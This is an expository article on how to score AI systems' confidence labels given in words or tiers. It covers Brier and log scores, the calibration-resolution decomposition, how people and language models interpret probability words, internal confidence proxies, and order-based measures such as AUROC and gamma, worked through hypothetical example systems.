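# Scoring AI confidence reports given in words or tiers

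## What a confidence label leaves out

A confidence label is a word, phrase or tier from an ordered set that an AI system uses to indicate its confidence in an answer. Examples include "likely", "high confidence" and "tier 2". To find out whether such labels can be trusted, an evaluator grades many labelled answers right or wrong and compares the labels with the grades. The usual tools for this come from weather forecasting, where a forecast is a probability ("30% chance of rain") and the score measures how far the probabilities were from what happened.

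A confidence label such as "high" leaves out the probability needed to compute a numerical score. When a system gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the error is unremarkable if "high" means 70%, since about three in ten such answers should be wrong, but it is a rare and serious miss if "high" means 99%. The evaluator therefore needs a mapping that assigns each label a probability of being correct. If the system's developer hasn't published one, the evaluator has to supply it.

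Evaluators encounter confidence labels partly because developers want their systems to express uncertainty in words. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asked for conversational phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and no percentages unless a user or developer requests them. Anyone grading the answers people actually receive therefore has to work with words. The Model Spec also ranks outcomes from a confident right answer at the top to a confident wrong answer at the bottom, but it doesn't define "confident" numerically.

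Researchers also ask for labels on purpose. In one version of their experiments in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a model end each answer with low, medium or high. The prompt defined the labels only in words ("high" meant that the answer was likely correct), so the researchers had to assign them numbers to score the results. They chose 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that verbal expressions of confidence usually need an extra step like this before anyone can compare them.

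### Two systems with the same accuracy

In a hypothetical example, two systems each answer 1,000 questions and label every answer as high, medium or low confidence.

| | High | Medium | Low | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, correct / total | 450 / 500 | 180 / 300 | 50 / 200 | 680 / 1,000 |
| System A, observed accuracy | 90% | 60% | 25% | 68% |
| System B, correct / total | 560 / 800 | 93 / 150 | 27 / 50 | 680 / 1,000 |
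| System B, observed accuracy | 70% | 62% | 54% | 68% |

The observed accuracy of a label is the share of answers with that label that are correct. The base rate is the share of all answers that are correct. Here it is 68% for both systems, so overall accuracy does not distinguish them.

Most people would prefer System A's labels to System B's, and they can see why from the counts, without mapping the labels to numbers. A user who acts only on A's high-confidence answers will be right nine times in ten, and one who discards its low-confidence answers loses mostly wrong ones. System B labels four out of five of its answers high-confidence, and its low-confidence answers are still right more often than not. It is harder to tell how much better A's labels are, or whether B's are any good at all.

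### Scoring a probability

The most common score is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. An answer with a stated probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score for weather forecasts. The original version added up the errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave twice the modern score.

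The log score is the main alternative. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the penalty for an answer given at 0.9 is 0.105 if it is right and 2.303 if it is wrong. The penalty has no upper limit, so if an evaluator reads "certain" as a probability of exactly 1, a single wrong answer with that label makes the whole score infinite.

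Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what it believes. Brier cared about this because forecasters game bad scores. It can be easier to work out which forecast the scoring system will reward than to work out the weather. To see why his score resists gaming, take a forecaster who believes an answer is correct with probability $b$ and reports $p$. The expected score is

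$$b(1-p)^2+(1-b)p^2=(p-b)^2+b(1-b),$$

and this is smallest when $p=b$. Compare a score that charges the plain distance between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who is 70% sure expects to pay 0.42 for saying so, and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so exaggeration pays. Under the Brier score honesty costs 0.21 and the false claim of certainty costs 0.30.

This guarantee applies to a forecaster who chooses the number. If a system writes "high" and can't know which number the evaluator will assign to that word, it can't aim for the best score in the way the argument assumes.

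Scoring these labels requires assigning them numbers, and high = 0.9, medium = 0.6, low = 0.3 seems reasonable. Under that mapping, System A's 500 high-confidence answers add 450 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.81 = 45 to its total squared error. Its medium answers add 72 and its low answers 38, so the total is 155 over 1,000 answers, a Brier score of 0.155. System B's high, medium and low answers add 200, 35.4 and 15.3, which gives a Brier score of 0.251.

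A forecaster who can't distinguish one answer from another could give every answer the base rate, 0.68, and this constant forecast would score 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218. Brier used the same benchmark in 1950, but noted that forecasters don't know the base rate in advance and have to estimate it. System A does comfortably better than the constant forecast, and System B does worse. The log score gives the same order, with 0.478 for A, 0.627 for the constant forecast and 0.752 for B.

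B's labels score worse than no labels, but 200 of B's 251 points come from its high-confidence answers, and the evaluator, not B, decided that "high" meant 0.9.

### Splitting the Brier score

A confidence label can do well or badly in two respects that a single score runs together. Calibration is the agreement between the probability assigned to a label and its observed accuracy. Discrimination is the degree to which the labels separate correct answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers they stand for. (The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, looks only at the order of the labels.)

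Evaluators often report calibration on its own, as the expected calibration error (ECE). This is the average gap between assigned probability and observed accuracy, weighted by how often each label occurs. When a system reports probabilities on a fine scale, evaluators have to sort them into bins, and the result depends on the bins they choose. With three labels, each label is its own bin. System A's only gap is at the low label, 0.30 against 0.25 on a fifth of the answers, so its ECE is 0.01. System B's is 0.175. However, Wang and colleagues point out that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, even though it gives correct and incorrect answers the same number. The constant forecast of 0.68, for example, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

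The Brier score takes in both properties, and a little algebra pulls them apart. Let $w_k$ be the share of answers with label $k$, $p_k$ the probability that the mapping assigns to it, $a_k$ its observed accuracy and $\bar a$ the base rate. Within one label the average squared error is

$$a_k(1-p_k)^2+(1-a_k)p_k^2=(p_k-a_k)^2+a_k(1-a_k).$$

This is the identity from the argument about honest reporting, with observed accuracy in place of belief. The first term is the penalty for assigning the label a number that differs from its observed accuracy. The second term is the variation between right and wrong answers within the label, which remains whatever number is assigned.

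Averaging over the labels leaves the scatter term $\sum w_k a_k(1-a_k)$ to deal with. Here Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, uses the law of total variance: the variance of all the outcomes equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' averages. All the outcomes together have variance $\bar a(1-\bar a)$, so the scatter within labels is that amount minus the spread of the labels' accuracies around the base rate. Putting the pieces together,

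$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}.$$

Miscalibration raises the score and resolution lowers it. Base-rate uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate. The meteorologist Allan Murphy introduced this split for squared errors in 1973. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) derived a version for every strictly proper score, including the log score. A score is strictly proper if only the honest report achieves the best expected result.

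For the two systems, with high = 0.9, medium = 0.6 and low = 0.3, the parts are as follows.

| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.0005 | 0.0631 | 0.2176 | 0.1550 |
| System B | 0.0349 | 0.0018 | 0.2176 | 0.2507 |

A forecast beats the constant one only if its resolution exceeds its miscalibration. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses this as its test of usefulness. System A passes easily, but System B fails for two reasons. Its resolution is about a thirty-fourth of A's, because all three of its labels have accuracies fairly close to 68%. It also has a miscalibration penalty of 0.0349, of which 0.032 comes from the gap between 0.9 and the 70% accuracy of its high label.

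The values $p_k$ appear only in the formula's miscalibration term. Resolution and base-rate uncertainty depend only on the counts, so the evaluator's choice of $p_k$ cannot change them.

*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) calls resolution "discrimination", but resolution ignores direction, so it can be high even when the labels are the wrong way round. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that always predicts the opposite of the truth and so achieves the highest possible resolution. In a milder case, System A's high and low labels are swapped, so that "high" marks the answers that are right 25% of the time. Resolution stays at 0.0631, while the Brier score rises from 0.155 to 0.419 entirely because of miscalibration.

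### When the system supplies the number

Many current benchmarks avoid the mapping problem by asking for a probability. For *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and asked each of fifteen models released in 2025 and early 2026 every question three times. The questions covered spatial puzzles, arithmetic in which one error makes the answer wrong, the recall of single words from well-known books, and facts the models could not have known, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models had to state their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip, and 25 as a random guess among the four options.

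Here, the Brier score can be calculated directly, without interpreting the confidence reports. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score at 0.103, although Gemini answered 83% of the questions correctly and Claude 76%. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 with 70.5% correct. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367.

The benchmark's reference point is 0.1875, the expected Brier score of someone who guesses at random and says 25% every time. Five of the fifteen models did worse, but splitting the Brier score into its components suggests a milder reading for some of them. Base-rate uncertainty is lower for a random guesser, who is right 25% of the time (0.25 × 0.75), than for a model that is right two times in three. Claude Opus 4.1 was right 67.3% of the time, so a constant forecast at that rate would have scored about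 0.220. Its actual score of 0.191 was worse than the random guesser's but clearly better than it would have got by ignoring the differences between questions. The milder reading doesn't apply to Flash-Lite, which was right 55.3% of the time and would have scored about 0.247 with a constant forecast at that rate.

A model asked for numbers may not use the whole scale. Flash-Lite's replies bunched near 25 or between 80 and 100, and Wang and colleagues found that three small open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5. Such a model is close to using two or three labels, but it still chooses the numbers itself. If it repeatedly answers "90" and is right 60% of the time, the miscalibration is the model's, at least if it followed the instructions on the scale. It is much less clear whether to attribute miscalibration to System B when it answers "high" and is right 70%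 of the time, because it gave no number.

### Changing the numbers

Suppose the evaluator replaces 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 with each label's observed accuracy, which is 0.90, 0.60 and 0.25 for System A and 0.70, 0.62 and 0.54 for System B. This is the simplest kind of fitted mapping, one that the evaluator estimates from the system's own graded answers. Every $p_k$ now equals $a_k$, so measured miscalibration is zero for both systems. A's Brier score barely changes, from 0.155 to 0.1545, while B's falls from 0.251 to 0.2158, just below the constant forecast's. The log score follows the same pattern, with B's falling from 0.752 to 0.623, against 0.627 for the constant forecast.

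The replacement did not change either system's answers. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that miscalibration can be computed as the difference between the score of the original forecasts and their score after this replacement, so the replacement removes all measured miscalibration from any system. If System A's high and low labels were swapped, it would also score 0.1545, with "high" now standing for 25%. The result also makes the system look slightly better than it is, because the same answers are used to set the numbers and to compute the score.

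An evaluator who distrusts fitted numbers can set the numbers in advance, but then has to choose which ones to use. Wang and colleagues used 0.75 for high, 0.50 for medium and 0.25 for low. These values are no less reasonable than 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, but the two sets give rather different results for the two example systems.

| High, medium, low | Brier, A | Brier, B | ECE, A | ECE, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
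| 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.155 | 0.251 | 0.010 | 0.175 |
| 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.169 | 0.224 | 0.105 | 0.073 |
| Each label's observed accuracy | 0.1545 | 0.2158 | 0 | 0 |

A has the better Brier score with both sets of numbers because its resolution is much larger. On ECE, A looks nearly perfect and B badly overconfident with the first set, but B is better calibrated than A with the second.

Published results are open to the same doubt. After the training that Wang and colleagues propose, their main test model had an average ECE of 15.9% on eight mathematics benchmarks when it reported low, medium or high, and 8.6% when it reported two-decimal probabilities. They attribute the advantage of the probabilities to their finer grain. That must be part of the explanation, because AUROC was also lower with the labels, and changing the numbers assigned to the labels can't affect AUROC if their order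 stays the same. But their training data used "high" for every target of two thirds or more. A model could follow that rule, be right on 85% of its high-confidence answers, and still show a ten-point gap against the fixed value of 0.75. We can't tell from the averages how much of the 15.9% came from this kind of mismatch.

Wang and Zhang compared a word-based method with three that ask for numbers, using open-ended questions. The word-based method had the worst average ECE and AUROC. They converted its words to numbers using values from earlier work. The size of those values may partly explain the poor ECE, but it doesn't easily explain the poor AUROC.

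Whether System B did anything wrong depends on what "high" means. If the system used it to mean "more likely than not", scoring it as 0.9 penalizes the system for a claim it never made, and fitting the numbers corrects that. If the people who rely on the system read "high" as nine in ten, it misleads them on hundreds of answers, and fitting the numbers hides a real fault. The counts and every score in the table are the same in both cases, so they can't show how much of a good or bad score is due to the system and how much to the evaluator's choice of numbers.

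## Four things a label could mean

When a system labels an answer "likely", at least four different probabilities have a claim to be what the word means.

| What "likely" could mean | Evidence that reveals it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| What readers take it to mean (readers' values) | Surveys that ask people what probability the word conveys | Does the label give readers the right impression? |
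| What the developer told or trained the system to mean | Instructions, a published scale, training data | Does the system use the label as defined? |
| How often the system is right when it says it (observed accuracy) | Graded answers that carry the label | How far can someone who knows the system's record rely on it? |
| How confident the system is internally when it says it | Token probabilities, or agreement among repeated answers | Does the label reflect the system's own uncertainty? |

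Many systems, like those that follow OpenAI's Model Spec, were not taught numerical meanings for their labels, so there are none to check. Where a definition exists, it may not be about accuracy. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models on a table that reserved "possible" for confidence between 40% and 55%, "likely" for 55–70% and "certain" for above 90%. They defined confidence as how rarely the model contradicted an answer when asked the same question again. A model that tends to repeat its mistakes could follow this table perfectly and still be right on only a third of its "likely" answers.

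### A "perhaps" that is right 95% of the time

Suppose the answers a system labels "perhaps" are right 95% of the time. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies in which people put numbers on probability words, and "perhaps" averaged 50%. A new user will probably assume these answers have about an even chance of being right, and may recheck or discard them although 19 in 20 are right.

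A user who has worked with the system for months may have learned what its labels mean. Schuster and Degen argue in *I know what you're probably going to say* that listeners handle differences between speakers by adapting to each one. In the experiments for Schuster's dissertation, *Semantic-pragmatic adaptation*, brief exposure changed what people expected a speaker to mean by words like "might" and "probably". Once they have adapted to the system, users take "perhaps" to mean something close to 95%, which makes it a very useful label. But they can only learn this if they find out which of the system's answers were right, and often they don't.

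The system might be about 95% confident internally each time it says "perhaps". If so, it reports its confidence consistently but with an odd choice of word, and the developer could fix the problem by changing the word. Or it might be about 50% confident each time. Then "perhaps" is a fair report in ordinary English, and the system's estimate of its own ability is wrong. The graded answers and the reader survey would look the same in both cases.

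So the label misleads newcomers but serves regular users, and an evaluator who wants one verdict has to say whom the label is for. That choice determines whether "perhaps" means 50%, which gives these answers a Brier score of 0.25, or 95%, which gives them a score of 0.0475.

The case is plausible because people hedge for reasons other than doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a speaker who is sure a listener is wrong may say "you might have misunderstood" to be polite, especially to someone of higher status.

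### How people read probability words

Psychologists have studied the probabilities readers assign to verbal labels for more than half a century. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked 188 people what probability each of 41 words and phrases conveyed. "Quite likely" was rated 0.79 and "quite unlikely" 0.11, but if the two were symmetric, "quite unlikely" would be 0.21. An evaluator therefore can't calculate a negative label's value by subtracting the value of its positive opposite from one.

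Averages like these hide wide disagreement. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which estimates for "likely" ran from 0.5 to 0.95, and in their own pooled data the studies differed significantly on 29 of 35 expressions. People also choose different words for the same probability. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment in which 20 people used 111 different phrases for 11 probabilities shown as sectors on a spinner.

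People agree much better on the order of the words. Dhami and Wallsten found that although personal vocabularies differed greatly, phrases with the same rank in two people's vocabularies had similar meanings. This matters for AI labels because some measures need only the order.

Even the same person can attach different numbers to a word in different contexts. Wallsten and Budescu report that professional weather forecasters had for years used "chance" at work only for a 30%, 40% or 50% probability of rain, as the US National Weather Service required. This definition did not fix the word's meaning in medical examples. On average, the forecasters read "chance" as 0.39 when it described a twisted ankle being sprained, which is common, and as 0.18 when it described life-threatening effects from a flu shot, which are rare.

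The original paper, *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, also tested students on matched scenarios that differed only in the event's base rate. The students' interpretations looked like some kind of average of the word's meaning and the base rate. The effect was strong for neutral and high words such as "possible" and "usually", and much weaker for low ones such as "rarely". Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that the severity of the event also affects interpretation, and that strong context effects remain after accounting for base rate and severity. Wallsten and Budescu add that people who receive a verbal forecast tend to interpret it as a probability nearer 0.5 than the forecaster intended.

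These experiments concerned topics such as snow and illness, not answers from an AI system. But if the base-rate effect carries over, people will read "likely" as a higher probability when they think the system is usually right, and a survey that shows them only the word will not measure this.

Official definitions help only if people see them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers had in mind. The reports follow a standard in which "likely", for example, means 55–80%. Without the definitions, people's ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. The overlap rose to 66% when the numbers were in brackets beside the word, but only to 39% when readers had to click through to a table. Fewer than half of those readers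 opened it.

In the same study, the average best estimate for "likely" was 73% when the word appeared in the reports' sentences and 75% when it appeared alone. Both are above the 55–70% range that Eikema and colleagues taught their models, even though they drew on Vogel and colleagues' survey of how people interpret such words. A developer can therefore start from research on readers and still teach a meaning that many readers don't share.

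### Points, ranges and distributions

So far "likely" has sometimes meant a single number and sometimes a range. If it means exactly 70%, every answer with that label has a 70% chance of being right. If it means 55–80%, the word can be used correctly for any probability in that range, and the definition doesn't specify where a particular answer falls. A distribution also gives each probability in the range a weight.

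*Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, 1989) measured 18 expressions in several ways. Respondents gave the best single number for each expression, gave the range that fitted it, and chose the expressions that suited each multiple of 5%. The results agreed closely. Even one person's range for an expression can be wide. In the work that Wallsten and Budescu review, the median width was about 0.1 for "almost certain" and over 0.5 for "possible".

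Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues proposed a weighted version, called a membership function, in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (1986). It gives each probability $p$ a value $\mu(p)$ between 0 and 1 for how well the word describes it. A value of 1 at $p=0.7$ means that 0.7 is a perfect example of "likely". The function is not a probability distribution, and its value at 0.7 does not measure how often a speaker uses the word for that probability.

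The Brier score needs a point, so an evaluator has to reduce the function to one number. One option is its peak. Another is the weighted average

$$W=\frac{\int_0^1 p\,\mu(p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 \mu(p)\,dp}.$$

Suppose a reader gives 0.50 as the lowest acceptable value for "likely", 0.75 as the best and 0.90 as the highest. Wintle and colleagues turned such answers into a triangle that peaks at the best estimate. Here the peak is 0.75, but the weighted average is about 0.72. The evaluator has to choose between these two values even when there is only one reader, whose views are fully known.

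Observed accuracy has a similar gap. System A in the example was right on 60% of its 300 medium-confidence answers. Each answer may have had a 60% chance of being right, or half may have had a 40% chance and half an 80% chance. The expected count is 180 correct answers either way, so the two cases can't be told apart from the count. The difference matters because in the mixed case, a system that gave each answer its own probability would have an expected Brier score of 0.20 on this group, against 0.24 for a system that gave every answer 0.60.

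### How language models translate words and numbers

An evaluator could try asking the system what its words mean instead of running the survey. In an early study, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human readings for some English expressions but not all.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) tested 19 models on eleven expressions from "impossible" to "certain". They ranged from small open models such as Mistral-7B to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, both since superseded. Each model saw each expression ten times and had to reply with a whole number from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the replies with averages from 20 older studies of people.

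On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give higher numbers than people for the other words. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The human average of 37 describes few people, since their answers split between near zero and near fifty.

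Asking for a short explanation made most models more consistent with themselves but less consistent with one another. It also caused some strange failures, such as GPT-OSS-20B sometimes rating "almost certain" at 1% because it was estimating how often the prompt's wording would appear in ordinary text.

The same study included a round-trip test. The researchers drew a number between 0 and 100, asked the model for a word or short phrase to describe that probability, and then, in a separate query, asked what number the phrase stood for. The error is the distance between the two numbers. They ran the test 150 times on each model, five times for each of 30 draws.

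A model that ignores the number and always comes back with 50 has an expected error of 25, so a useful vocabulary has to beat that. Perfect consistency doesn't bring the error to zero either. If a model only ever returns $k$ different numbers, the best it can do is to divide the scale into $k$ equal parts and return the middle of each. The average distance to the middle is then a quarter of a part's width, or $25/k$. (For a scale of three labels this minimum would be 8.3 points.)

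| Model | Distinct numbers returned ($k$) | Minimum error ($25/k$) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |

Fifteen of the 19 models beat the constant answer. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano, Mistral-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama3-8B. Petridis and colleagues also shuffled each model's pairs of numbers 5,000 times to see how often chance would do as well, and couldn't distinguish Mistral-7B from chance.

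A low error means that a model's words and numbers agree when it is given the number. In ordinary use, the model is given no number and must first judge its own answer. GPT-5.5 could pass this test and still write "likely" on answers that are right 40% of the time. Petridis and colleagues warn that people will underestimate the probability a model means by "unlikely", but this follows only if the model uses the same translation when it picks words for its own answers. The translation may not be that stable. Belem and colleagues report in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) that models gave the same expression a higher number when it came with a statement they believed, an effect much larger than in people.

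Studies of models' own answers are less encouraging. Ulmer and colleagues tested whether five commercial models used strengthening phrases when their answers were correct and weakening phrases when they were wrong. Results ranged from perfect use to a negative correlation, where more confident wording tended to accompany wrong answers.

### Estimating internal confidence

Nobody can read a model's confidence off directly, so researchers use stand-ins. One comes from token probabilities. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the logits $z_i$ of the option letters and convert them into probabilities,

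$$c_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

With logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for four options, the model's confidence in its top choice is 61%.

A model's answer probabilities are a proxy because they sum to one over the options offered, so a model may appear confident in the best of four bad answers. They can also be miscalibrated. In free text, an answer's probability is split between wordings such as "Lisbon" and "It's Lisbon", so the probability of one wording understates the probability of the answer.

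Repeated sampling avoids the problem of wording. Eikema and colleagues drew ten responses per question for their training data and estimated confidence in an answer as the share of other responses that didn't contradict it. Another model judged which responses were contradictions, so its mistakes affect the estimate. With only ten samples, an agreement rate of 60% also has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, as wide as the "likely" band in their table. A more serious problem is that a model with a firm misconception will repeat the same wrong answer every time, which produces a high confidence estimate.

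Researchers also use semantic entropy, which combines the two sources. They group sampled answers by meaning and add up the token probabilities within each group. Entropy is low when most of the probability falls on one meaning and high when it is spread over several. It ranks answers by uncertainty but isn't the probability that an answer is right.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with these proxies in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. It uses token probabilities on eight classification tasks and semantic entropy on two tasks with free answers. The models stated their confidence as a score from 0 to 10, so the results are only indirect evidence about confidence stated in words.

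On the classification tasks, the average correlation between stated and internal confidence across individual answers was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. When the researchers averaged the confidences within each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between those averages was 0.48. A model's stated confidence can therefore be higher on tasks where its internal confidence is higher, but still give little indication of which individual answers have low internal confidence.

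Smaller base models (those without training to follow instructions) often gave 8 or 10 whatever the question, while the larger instruction-tuned models often had token probabilities close to 1. A correlation is hard to detect when either measure hardly varies, so these results are not enough to conclude that the models misreport what they "know". For the larger models, the problem lies partly in the proxy, token probability. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, in which many internal states produce the same score.

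Closer agreement with the internal proxy also didn't come with closer agreement with the facts. Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher average correlation with the proxy than base models, 0.172 against 0.118, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their stated confidence was clearly worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the token probabilities.

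Eikema and colleagues did score words, measuring how well a model's hedges matched the agreement among its repeated answers. A perfect match scores 1, and a model whose hedges are unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5. Before any special training, three open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 on a set of factual questions. Asking them to express their uncertainty raised their scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59.

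## Measuring discrimination without assigning numbers

An evaluator can check whether a system's "high" answers are right more often than its "low" ones without assigning a number to either word. Some measures use only the order of the labels. Others ignore the order and use only how the labels group the answers. Neither kind maps labels to numbers, so the evaluator's choice of numbers cannot raise or lower the system's score.

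In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested models that reported their confidence as numbers. They chose an order-based measure because such numbers are often on the wrong scale, even when higher numbers go with more correct answers.

### AUROC, with ties

Their measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence label than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means the labels do no better than chance, and anything lower means wrong answers tend to have higher labels than correct ones.

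With only a few labels, you can compute AUROC by counting pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Systems A and B from the earlier example each gave 680 correct and 320 wrong answers, so each has 217,600 such pairs.

| In the pair | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer has the higher label ($N_+$) | 148,500 | 46,939 |
| Both have the same label ($N_=$) | 51,600 | 140,322 |
| The wrong answer has the higher label ($N_-$) | 17,500 | 30,339 |

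For example, each of A's 450 correct high-confidence answers outranks the 270 wrong answers that A labelled medium or low, which gives 121,500 of the pairs in the first row. The other 27,000 come from correct medium answers and wrong low ones. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{N_+ + \tfrac12 N_=}{N_+ + N_= + N_-},$$

which is 0.80 for A and 0.54 for B.

A tie earns half a point, the average result of a coin toss between the two answers. This convention has little effect on fine-grained scores, which seldom tie, but a large effect here. If ties counted as failures, A would score 0.68 and B 0.22, and if they counted as successes, A would score 0.92 and B 0.86. An evaluator who uses ready-made software on three labels should check how it handles ties.

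AUROC stays the same when the labels are renumbered in the same order, so it can't detect overconfidence. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who gets a perfect AUROC of 1 by reporting 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one.

### Gamma and the pairs it drops

Psychologists have often used a different measure, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, to study whether people know which of their answers are right. It drops the tied pairs altogether:

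$$\gamma=\frac{N_+-N_-}{N_++N_-}.$$

System A gets 0.79 and System B gets 0.21. If there are no ties, gamma is exactly $2\times\text{AUROC}-1$, but with ties it can differ greatly from that value. *New improved gamma* (Higham and Higham, 2018) proved that the two approaches have much more in common than psychologists had thought.

A hypothetical System C is also right on 680 of 1,000 questions, but it labels 990 answers high and only 10 low. One of the ten low answers is correct. Of all the pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, only 6,422 (about 3%) have different labels, and the correct answer has the higher label in 6,111 of them. C's gamma is therefore 0.90, better than A's. Its AUROC of 0.51 describes it much more fairly, since a user who discards C's low-confidence answers still faces 311 mistakes among the other 990.

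A system could get a gamma of 1 by marking one wrong answer low and everything else high. Some researchers add 0.5 to each cell of the table to deal with empty cells, as *Judgment of Learning Accuracy in High-functioning Adolescents and Adults* did, but this system would still get 0.73. If the labels never vary, gamma is zero divided by zero, so *Effects of Age-Related Stereotype Threat on Metacognition* had to leave out a participant whose bets never varied. AUROC gives such a participant 0.5.

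*Measuring ordinal association in situations that contain tied scores* (Gonzalez and Nelson, 1996) recommends dropping ties when the procedure forces them, as when people rate many items on a scale with few points. That is a reasonable defence of System A, which had three labels for 1,000 answers. System C had the same three labels but put 99% of its answers under one of them, so many of its ties were not forced. Gamma drops both kinds of tie, and it can even rise when a system discards detail. If A used one label in place of medium and low, its gamma would rise from 0.79 to 0.83.

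### How much a label tells about correctness

Mutual information ignores the order of the labels and uses only the groups. It measures how much uncertainty about whether an answer is correct disappears once the label is known. The uncertainty beforehand is the entropy of correctness,

$$H(C)=-\bar a\log_2\bar a-(1-\bar a)\log_2(1-\bar a),$$

where $\bar a$ is the base rate. At 68% this is 0.904 bits. The uncertainty afterwards, $H(C\mid L)$, is the same formula applied to each label's observed accuracy and averaged over the answers. For System A it is 0.688 bits, so the mutual information is 0.216 bits. Dividing by the original uncertainty gives

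$$\frac{I(C;L)}{H(C)}=\frac{0.904-0.688}{0.904}=0.24.$$

A's labels remove 24% of the uncertainty about correctness. B's remove 0.6%.

In natural-log units, mutual information also equals the improvement in the log score when the forecast is each label's observed accuracy instead of the base rate. It is the log score's counterpart to resolution, and swapping the labels "high" and "low" does not change either measure.

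Small samples inflate mutual information. Even randomly chosen labels differ slightly in accuracy by chance, and mutual information counts any difference, in either direction, as information. With $K$ labels and $N$ answers, the inflation averages about $(K-1)/(2N)$ in natural-log units. For three random labels on 50 answers, this is 3% of the entropy at a 68% base rate, about five times what B's labels achieve on 1,000 answers.

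The usual correction is to shuffle the right and wrong grades randomly among the answers, which breaks any link between grades and labels, and recompute the mutual information. The average over a few thousand shuffles estimates how much of the original figure is due to chance, and the evaluator subtracts it. For B, this would leave about 0.5%. Only about one shuffle in sixty would reach B's original figure, so B's labels probably do carry some information, though very little.

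| | AUROC | Gamma | Share of uncertainty removed (uncorrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.239 |
| System A, high and low swapped | 0.20 | −0.79 | 0.239 |
| System A, medium and low merged | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.190 |
| System B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.006 |
| System C | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.012 |

The measures rank B and C differently because C's low label is very informative about ten answers, while B's labels are slightly informative about many more.

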